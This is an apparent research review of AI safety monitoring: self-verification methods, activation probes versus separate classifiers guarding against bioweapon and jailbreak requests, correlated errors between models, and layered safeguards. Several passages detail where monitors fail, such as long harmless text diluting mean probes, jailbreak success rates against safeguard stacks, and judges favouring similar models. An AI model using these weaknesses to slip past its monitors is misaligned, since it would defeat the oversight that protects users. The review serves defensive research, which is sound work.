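*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found no single pattern among leading models. Mathematicians marked 1,860 steps in 200 proofs written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and the same three models then tried to find the errors.

Gemini and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's proofs, probably because those errors were harder to find. Gemini's result is therefore not clear evidence that it accepts its own errors more readily. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly every step from all three models, so its main problem was general leniency.

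### Changing the test instead of the weights

*Verification Mirage* also proposes MirageCheck, a method that uses the same model throughout but changes what the model has to do. It rechecks only the answers that the model accepted at first:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. This produces a rival answer.
2. It compares the two answers without the image and writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might be "Which lung contains the shadow?"
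3. In a fresh conversation, it looks at the image and answers only this question, without seeing either of the original answers.
4. It then receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, and chooses the one that the observation supports. The first answer passes only if the model chooses it.

The rival answer does not count as a second vote. It only determines which detail the model has to look for. The table compares this method with three others, averaged over the six models. The figures for right answers follow from the reported accuracy:

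| Method, same model throughout | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the answer is correct | 71% | 81% |
| Solve again and compare | 90% | 94% |
| Describe the image before seeing the answer | 59% | 74% |
| MirageCheck | 45% | 64% |

MirageCheck accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the next best method, which was to describe the image first. Other averages in the paper imply a difference of 19.4 points. MirageCheck also rejected more right answers, but greater strictness does not explain all of the improvement. When the researchers randomly rejected the same number of accepted answers on one dataset, the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers was 55%, compared with 64% for MirageCheck.

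Extra computation also does not explain why MirageCheck accepts fewer wrong answers. MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, so the researchers also tried a majority vote among nine ordinary checks. On questions where both methods gave a verdict, the vote accepted 76% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 56%.

The method also helped when the model used the verdicts to revise its answers. After five rounds, average accuracy had fallen from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-verification, but was 41.3% with MirageCheck. Even with MirageCheck, the model corrected few of its original mistakes.

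Other experiments suggest that the procedure matters. Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B became much better at judging proof steps when it reasoned for longer, but that taking a majority vote among quick judgements barely helped the smaller GPT-oss-20B. It is less clear whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it did, but Roytburg and colleagues found little support for this with a stricter comparison. Training can also help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to check their own solutions became much more accurate at it, and also learned to check other models' solutions.

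A better checking procedure can't give a model knowledge it lacks. On MedXpert-QA, the hardest of the five medical datasets, MirageCheck separated right from wrong answers no better than a simple check did, and both were close to chance. Lu and colleagues similarly found that verification helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, and less with questions that depend on recalling facts. A model can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated numbers, but to check an obscure fact it usually has to know the fact already.

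In the medical experiments, changing the checking procedure and changing whose answers the models judged had roughly similar effects. With the simple check, models accepted right answers about 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones. MirageCheck widened this gap to about 20 points. In the smaller experiment, having models judge other models' answers instead of their own widened the gap by about 7 points. The comparison is rough because the two effects come from different samples and the second depends heavily on Gemma 4.

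The two changes could also work together, because a different model might notice a detail that the policy misreads every time. The researchers did not test MirageCheck with a second model. If the policy keeps making the same mistake, a developer who can run nine calls to it could try sending some of them to another model instead.

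## Do monitors built on the policy's activations miss what separate classifiers catch?

Probes on a policy's activations and separate classifiers each catch some attacks that the other misses, and combining them can work better than using either alone. Much of the evidence comes from two studies at Anthropic, neither of which tests whether a probe is especially weak on the inputs where its own policy fails.

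### Reusing the layers of Claude 3

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built gates that read only the user's prompt and decide whether it seeks help with biological weapons. They trained three linear probes on the activations of a large model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family:

- The mean probe averages the activations over all tokens and scores the average.
- The moving-average probe uses the same weights but scores every token separately. It updates a running value m by the rule m_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × m_(t−1), where s_t is the score of token t, and the highest value of m becomes the final score.
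- The suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains dangerous biological information, and reads the activations at the last token.

The moving average matters for long prompts. If 50 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the average over the whole prompt is 0.005, which looks harmless, but the moving average passes 0.96 after five tokens in a row that score 1.

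The researchers also tested a copy of the policy with one retrained layer. For comparison, they fine-tuned four smaller models from the same family, which needed about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% of the policy's compute. They trained all the gates on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude 3.5 models, half harmful and half harmless.

The harmful test prompts came from two places. About 4,000 were altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions. Another 2,500 came from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers measured performance by AUROC at low false alarm rates:

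| Gate | Assumed compute, as a share of the policy's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as the 25% classifier |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% classifier |

Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one. The retrained gates did as well on the test as some fully trained classifiers, even though their loss was much higher on prompts like those in the training data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the large model's features helped these gates generalise to unfamiliar attacks.

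#### Where the attacks came from

The red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models, but the probes read a Claude 3 model. A prompt that defeats one model may not defeat the other, so the test cannot show whether a probe fails on the same prompts as the policy it reads.

The comparison may also favour the probes. The red-teamers were trying to get past separate classifiers and knew nothing about the new detectors, so their prompts may exploit weaknesses of separate classifiers that probes don't share. The test also leaves out attacks that fooled an earlier output classifier, because the researchers kept only prompts whose replies that classifier had judged harmful.

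#### Fewer false alarms from two stages

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried using a cheap gate as a filter. It passes any prompt that looks safe and sends the rest to a classifier as large as the policy. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second, then

total cost = c₁ + f × c₂

If a probe uses 0.1% of the policy's compute and a filter sends on 5% of prompts, the total is 5.1%. In this role, the moving-average probe and the retrained layer each reduce compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

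Some two-stage systems did slightly better than the large classifier alone, which the researchers attribute to uncorrelated errors. But only uncorrelated false alarms help here, because the system blocks a prompt only if both the filter and the large classifier flag it. The filter can therefore remove the classifier's false alarms, but it cannot catch an attack that the classifier misses, and any attack that the filter passes gets through.

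### A probe that reads whole exchanges

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe scores the exchange at each token, so it can stop a reply partway through, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one share the same harmless opening, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that opening.

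The researchers changed the training in two ways. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. They then weighted the loss at each position by

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j)

where z_t is the averaged raw score at position t and the sum runs over all positions j. If three positions have averaged scores of −3, 0 and 3, they get about 0.2%, 5% and 95% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe therefore has to become confident only somewhere, and it can rate the harmless opening as harmless at little cost. In a harmless exchange, a confident alarm at any point is expensive. When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number.

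The test set had about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used for training. The researchers set each gate's threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one about three times larger, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through.

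Averaging the raw scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked substantially better than either one alone. Averaging the two separate classifiers gave only a modest improvement.

### What a lower rank correlation means

To explain this difference, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare how the gates ranked the attacks. The correlation is 1 if two gates put the attacks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two separate classifiers, so they conclude that the probe and the Haiku classifier make more independent errors.

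A rank correlation reveals little about rare misses, though. Suppose that two gates each score 1,000 attacks and miss the 14 to which they give the lowest scores. Both of these invented cases are possible:

| How the gates rank the attacks | Rank correlation | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same 14 attacks come last, and the other 986 are in unrelated orders | About 0.04 | 14 |
| The orders match, except that the last 14 attacks swap places with the 14 above them | Above 0.999 | 0 |

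The gates with almost unrelated rankings miss exactly the same attacks, and those with almost identical rankings share no misses. Counting the attacks that both gates missed would measure the overlap directly.

The improvement from averaging is better evidence that the gates complement each other, but it has two possible causes. One gate may give high scores to attacks that the other misses. Or the gates may raise false alarms on different conversations, which lets the designer lower the threshold and catch more attacks without raising more false alarms overall.

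The researchers chose the weights for each average using the same exchanges they tested it on, which makes the averages look better than they would on new attacks. This probably matters little for the average of the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well.

#### Different weights or a different design?

The two separate classifiers are both language models from Anthropic, fine-tuned on the same examples. The probe is a linear classifier trained with a different loss function, and its labels were graded scores from another classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4. Any of these differences could explain why the probe's rankings differ from those of the two separate classifiers.

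A probe on an unrelated model's activations would help separate the causes of the low agreement. If it agreed with the Haiku classifier as little as the Sonnet probe did, the probe's design would be the likely cause. A separate classifier from another developer would show whether the two Anthropic classifiers agree unusually closely.

#### Which policy did the attacks defeat?

These results measure how strongly the gates' failures correlate with each other, so the probe could still tend to fail where Sonnet 4 does. Testing that would require attacks known to defeat Sonnet 4.

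The paper does not name the model that the 7,000 attacks targeted. One caption calls Sonnet 4 "the protected model", but the models guarded in the paper's red-teaming campaigns were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the attacks came from one of those campaigns, the probe scored another model's replies using Sonnet 4's activations. The 1.4% would then include attacks that Sonnet 4 might have refused, and the probe's miss rate on Sonnet 4's own failures could be higher or lower.

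### The system that guards Sonnet 4.5

The probe in the final system sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a Haiku classifier. For those exchanges, the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe's raw score + 0.45 × classifier's raw score

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The designers gave the probe a loose threshold to reduce the risk of missing a real attack, so it sends on about 110 times as many exchanges as the system eventually flags.

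Red-teamers then attacked the complete system, which partly addresses the earlier objection that nobody had attacked the probes directly. The table compares this campaign with three earlier ones. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the system to answer at least six of eight target questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Gates | Policy | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities |
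|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 |
| One separate classifier for whole exchanges | Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and separate classifier together | Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 |

No attack on the system with the probe got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. The system also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, at 0.5 per 100,000 attempts, against 0.9 for the two separate classifiers in sequence. But red-teamers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is too few to show that the probe made the system more robust. At the two classifiers' rate of 5 in 569,000, they would expect to find 1.7 in that many attempts, and would find one or none about 48% of the time. The guarded policy also differed between the campaigns.

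The saving in compute is much clearer. The system with the probe used about an eighth as much compute as the two separate classifiers run in sequence, and it showed no sign of a large loss in robustness.

### Google's probes on unfamiliar prompts

A probe's misses can come from how it combines activations rather than from what the activations contain. Kramár and colleagues found an example of this when they tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of these probes only on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds, including prompts of up to about a million tokens. They also prompted three Gemini models to classify the same requests in words. One was Flash itself, so that classifier shared all its weights with the policy.

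| Gate | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New jailbreaks missed | False alarms on harmless security questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 10.1% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
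| Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 25.5% |
| Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 6.7% |

The mean linear probe missed almost every long attack because the harmless text diluted the dangerous part. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it had much the same problem. The rolling version takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so surrounding text cannot dilute a short dangerous passage. All three probes read the policy's activations, so those activations already contained the information needed to catch most long attacks.

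Training on long prompts also reduced the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks, to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times more expensive.

The rolling probe is useful to compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate, larger model, because both wrongly flagged the same share of harmless security questions. Pro caught more of the new jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, while the probe caught more of the long attacks and known jailbreaks. However, the probe flagged 0.7% of short everyday prompts, compared with 0.2% for Pro.

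Flash caught the most new jailbreaks of the four gates with the lowest miss rates on long attacks, even though it had the same weights as the policy. Some of its advantage came from being stricter, since it flagged more harmless security questions than Pro or the rolling probe did. A prompted model can also use all of its computation to judge whether a request is dangerous, while a probe can only use what the policy computed for a different task.

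Kramár and colleagues also combined the rolling probe with prompted Flash. The probe classified the clear cases, and the remaining prompts, about 8%, went to Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either gate alone, although the error bars were wide. If the improvement is real, two gates can complement each other even when both depend on the policy's weights. The similar result at Anthropic therefore does not show that the separate classifier helped because its weights were separate.

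*Beyond Linear Probes* provides more evidence that a better head can catch more. It adds terms to a linear probe that multiply activations together:

score = b + w · z + Σ λ_r (u_r · z)² + higher powers

Here z is the average activation vector, and b, w, λ_r and u_r are learned. The linear probe had the same activations but could not use combinations of them. Using these combinations raised accuracy by up to 10% for some categories of harmful prompt on some models.

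### Catching the policy's own harmful replies

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, came closer to measuring joint failure, because their harmful test cases were replies that the policy had actually produced. The policy was Qwen2.5-32B. They compared probes on its activations with two separate models that read the text. One was a smaller Qwen2.5 model that they fine-tuned on the same data as the probes, and the other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier. They set each threshold for a 1% false alarm rate on one set of replies, then measured the results on another:

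| Gate | AUROC | Harmful replies caught | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% |

The rolling probe and the fine-tuned model have similar AUROC scores and caught the same share of harmful replies, but the probe raised 34 times as many false alarms.

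The ranking changed when the gates judged replies while the policy was still writing them. The rolling probe caught 91.3% of harmful replies and flagged 1.7% of safe ones. The fine-tuned model caught only 57.5% and flagged 16.3% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard, designed for this task, caught the most harmful replies, at 94.8%, and flagged 5.8% of safe ones. It used about 760,000 times as much extra compute as the rolling probe.

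Guan and colleagues do not report how many harmful replies two gates both missed. In the table, the rolling probe missed 7.2% of harmful replies and Qwen3Guard missed 4.9%, so the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0% to 4.9%. Both text monitors also come from the same model family as the policy, so the study does not test a gate unrelated to the policy.

### Unsafe actions by agents

Agents can do harm without writing anything that looks harmful. An agent asked to review an invoice might pay it instead, using the right name and amount. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested whether safety classifiers notice this kind of problem. They used pairs of records with identical messages and final actions. Only the description of the tool the agent called differed, making the action safe in one record and unsafe in the other.

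Three open safety classifiers did no better than chance at giving the unsafe version in each pair a higher danger score. But a linear direction in their hidden states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent had not called, as it should if the direction reflects the safety of the action. The classifiers had computed the relevant information but had not used it in their verdicts.

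Jiao and Anderson then trained probes on an ordinary model, Qwen3-4B, as it read records from six benchmarks. They measured performance by macro-F1, which balances misses against false alarms and gives safe and unsafe records equal importance:

| Gate | Macro-F1, probes trained on all six benchmarks | Macro-F1, tested benchmark left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Best open safety classifier, as released | 62.3 | 61.1 |
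| Linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Probe that combines several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The probes lost most of their advantage when they had no training examples from the benchmark they were tested on. In that setting, the linear probe on a Llama model scored only 58.3, below the best classifier. When the researchers fine-tuned all of Qwen3-4B on the same six benchmarks, it scored about 84, between the two probes. The large lead in the first column therefore came mainly from suitable training data.

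These probes read the activations of a second model that receives the agent's record as text, never those of the agent itself, so each is a separate gate with a probe as its output layer. On a benchmark of records from five other agents, including GPT-4o, the linear probe scored 67.9 and the best safety classifier scored 43.3. Jiao and Anderson's results are therefore good evidence for reading hidden states instead of a classifier's final answer, but not for sharing weights with the policy.

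### Robots that are about to fail

Robots often use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models' failures are easier to label than harmful text because the robot either completes its task or does not.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that reads the last-layer features of such a policy and estimates whether the current attempt will fail. The network was trained on successful and failed attempts at some tasks, then tested on others. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, its best version had an AUROC of 0.780 on the new tasks. Measuring how far the same features lay from those of earlier attempts scored 0.739, and measuring how much ten sampled actions varied scored at most 0.708. On OpenVLA, a widely used open policy, the network's best version scored 0.735.

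*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a method that limits the share of successful attempts that trigger an alarm. It calibrates the threshold on familiar tasks, so the limit may not hold when the robot attempts a new one.

#### A high score with too many warnings

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports a much higher score for a probe on OpenVLA. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. In the failed attempts, a linear probe separated the last 15 steps before failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A monitor that checked how much the actions changed when the image shifted slightly scored 0.496, no better than chance.

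The probe's test was easier than the one in *SAFE*. Its training and test attempts used the same five tasks, starting positions and random seed. The test also compared steps within failed attempts, so the probe could have scored well by tracking how far each attempt had progressed. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same probe scored 0.689.

Even at 0.972, the probe was not a usable alarm. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on undistorted images, it averaged 3.32 warnings per attempt. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because the policy also failed in 43 of 100 ordinary attempts with undistorted images. But a robot that stopped for every warning would also interrupt many successful attempts.

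#### Watching the movements instead

A monitor can also ignore the policy's activations and use only its motor commands. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested this on three other robot policies in simulation. The best signal was how often the movement changed direction, which predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.93, 0.79 and 0.91. Counting commands that exceeded a speed limit, a common safety check, scored only 0.41 to 0.69.

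These scores cannot be compared directly with those for OpenVLA because the policies and tasks differ. Gupta calculated each signal over a whole attempt, so the results do not show how early a monitor could have detected a failure. Still, a rule with no learned weights can detect many failures if the policy hesitates or moves back and forth, though it would miss a robot that moves smoothly towards the wrong object.

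A monitor of this kind shares no weights with the policy but still depends on what the policy perceives. If the policy cannot detect an obstacle, its features and movements may both look normal. The closest equivalent to a separate classifier would be a gate with its own view of the scene, like the lidar monitor in the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues. Mahato and Ren did not compare their probe with any monitor that reads the images directly, so their results don't show whether the policy's activations reveal more about a coming failure than the scene itself does.

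## How independent are the errors of different models and of layered safeguards?

A designer who worries that a gate shares its policy's blind spots can build the gate from another developer's model. Several groups have measured how much the errors of separate models still overlap. Their measures look alike but can give very different numbers for the same pair of models.

### Wrong answers that models share

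*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly using answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, average pair | Same wrong option by chance |
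|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Chance agreement is lower on the second leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options instead of four. Almost every pair agreed more often than chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed the most, picking the same wrong option 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. A designer who used one to guard the other would gain almost nothing from choosing models from different companies.

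In a regression on the Hugging Face data, two unrelated models of average accuracy agree on 39.8% of their shared errors. A shared developer adds 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture adds 7.6, so two models with both in common would agree on about 54%. Replacing a related gate with an unrelated one would therefore lower agreement from 54% to 40%, which removes about a third of the excess over the 13% expected by chance. On Helm, where many models are proprietary and the regression leaves out architecture, a shared developer adds only 2.2 points.

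More accurate models also agree more often, which makes it harder for a designer to get both accuracy and independence. Two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 14 points more often on Helm. On Helm, choosing two strong models raises agreement much more than choosing two models from the same company.

Two models can give the same wrong answer without sharing a flaw. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike. A mistake in the answer key can also make two models that answered correctly appear to share an error, and such questions probably account for a larger share of a strong model's errors than of a weak model's.

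Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models by comparing those models' answers with their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a wrong answer passed whenever the judge had made the same mistake. They often overrated models more when those models came from the judge's own company or shared its architecture. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong.

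### Similarity beyond chance

Agreement on shared errors leaves out how often two models err together in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that covers all questions, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

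CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Observed agreement is the average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o), where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. Expected agreement is

a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and n is the number of options. The first term covers agreement on right answers. The second covers agreement on wrong ones, assuming that independent models spread their errors evenly over the n − 1 wrong options.

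In an invented example, models A and B answer 100 questions with four options each, and each gets 80 right:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 70 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 10 (same wrong option on 6) |

Suppose both models always put all their probability on one option. They give the same answer to 76 questions, so observed agreement is 0.76. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.653. CAPA is therefore (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. A value of 0 would mean A and B agree no more than independent models would, and 1 would mean they always agree.

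The probabilities matter when a model is unsure. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models choose different answers although their probabilities are nearly identical. CAPA records an agreement of 0.50 on that question, while comparing only the chosen answers would give 0.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 open models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Average similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. But CAPA's baseline assumes that an independent model errs on random questions, so shared difficulty raises the score even if the models share no flaws. Both leaderboard studies also predate the current generation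 of models.

Similarity also predicts how leniently one model judges another. Nine models graded free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers, and each gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). These scores include correct answers that were accepted, so they do not directly measure how often judges accept wrong ones.

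### Forecasts and rubric judgements

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

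That conclusion is too strong, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose that two forecasters each pick a probability at random between 0 and 1, and that half of the events happen. Their forecasts have nothing in common, but the outcome contributes a variance of 1/4 to both errors and each random forecast adds only 1/12. The correlation between their errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

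A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of shared misjudgement. The direction of the errors is better evidence, because all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied judgements closer to a gate's. They compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with fast models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A decision model returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. All five models judged whether, or how well, the same texts met a grading rubric's criteria, and people had already labelled each case.

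The language models usually repeated the most confident errors of the other kind of judge, even though language models can reason before they answer. When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

This overlap limits what a second judge can add. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a cascade in which a decision model keeps its confident verdicts and passes uncertain cases to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the cascade was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. It saved money, though, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much to run.

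Some of these shared errors may come from the labels. On criteria rated on a scale, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human raters. Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than people did on six of the seven sets of these criteria. The human raters may have followed a convention that the rubric did not state. The Decider is also a fine-tuned Qwen model, so its different output format does not make it a different kind of network.

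### Programs written by different models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, reran Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

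One geometric mistake caused many of the shared failures. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle through all three points, which is larger than necessary if the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of several agents.

Using a different agent system made identical failures only slightly less common. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs written by the same system failed on exactly the same inputs (65%), compared with 87 of the 158 pairs written by different systems (55%).

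Majority voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, which Ron and colleagues present as strong support for the technique. But a single bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Of the 17,296 groups of three, 11,844 never failed, but at least 10,296 of these had to succeed because they contained two or more of the 27 programs that never failed. Most of the benefit therefore came from good programs outvoting bad ones, rather than from programs failing on different inputs.

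Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. On average, 65.9% of program pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than they would by chance. Voting raised the share of fully correct results from 88% for single programs to 90% with three programs and 91% with five.

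They also calculated how much voting would have helped if failures had been independent, and what share of that gain it achieved:

| Programs in the vote | All from one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

This is one of the more direct comparisons between shared and separate weights. Mixing models captured less than half of the possible gain, but well over one and a half times as much as using a single model did. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The baseline assumes all tests are equally hard, so shared difficulty probably accounts for part of the missing gain in both columns.

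Although the mixed groups had more independent errors, they were fully correct 91% of the time, compared with 94% for groups of five programs from one model. Strong models may have supplied more of the single-model groups, because more of their programs passed the initial screening.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, whereas both leaderboard studies found more similarity among accurate models. The results conflict partly because Nogueira and colleagues counted a shared failure whenever two programs failed the same test, even if their wrong outputs differed, while Kim and colleagues counted only identical wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues calculated agreement as a share of the questions that at least one model got wrong, the increase for two strong models shrank from 5 points to 2 on Hugging Face and from 14 to 8 on Helm. Because some increase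 remains, the rest of the conflict may come from the different tasks or from the small number of models in the coding study.

### Layered safeguards against jailbreaks

Developers often place several gates around one policy, hoping that each will stop what the others miss. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak defences. One was a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters, and two were linear probes on Vicuna's activations. The other four included text filters and a system prompt that encourages refusal.

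Researchers ran an automated attack against each safeguard with the same 100 harmful requests and recorded which requests succeeded. For each pair of safeguards, they calculated φ, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no results. It is 1 if exactly the same requests succeed against both and 0 if the successes are unrelated. The fifteen pairs without the guard model had values between 0.49 and 0.65, which looks like a substantial shared weakness.

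But the attack produced almost the same correlation with no safeguard in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against the unprotected model, the results of the runs correlated at an average φ of 0.620. Five pairs of safeguards exceeded that average by at most 0.026, but the three estimates behind the average differed by up to 0.094, so no pair was measurably more correlated than two runs of the same attack without a safeguard.

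Much of the correlation arose because some requests succeeded far more easily than others. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded without any safeguard lowered the average φ among the fifteen pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On Llama 2, which resists attacks better, the same adjustment lowered the average φ by only 34%.

These results say little about how two effective safeguards would overlap, because most of the seven barely worked against this attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts:

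| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% |
| Probe on an early layer | 0 | 73.5% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 30 | 71.1% |
| Separate guard model | 786 | 1.4% |

A gate that blocks nothing lets through every failure of the policy. Two such gates therefore fail on the same prompts, so their failures have a φ of 1, whatever the gates were designed to detect. For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always testing the unprotected model on the same prompts.

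The table also gives each gate's catch rate on the policy's own failures. The guard model stopped about 98% of Vicuna's harmful replies. The middle-layer probe stopped about 3%, although it had separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93. This gap may not be due to separate weights alone, because the guard was also a full network trained to classify harmful text, while the probe was a single linear layer. The result also depends on the policy, since a probe on the middle layer of Llama 2 blocked about half of the optimised prompts in a separate test. A fairer comparison would use a linear probe on the guard model's activations, trained on the same examples as the Vicuna probe.

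#### What the assembled stack does

Testing safeguards separately did not predict how the complete stack would perform. Apart from the guard model, there were six safeguards, and 47% of the requests defeated all six when each was tested separately. The six together should therefore have let 47% succeed, but an attack on the assembled stack succeeded on 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than its stronger member.

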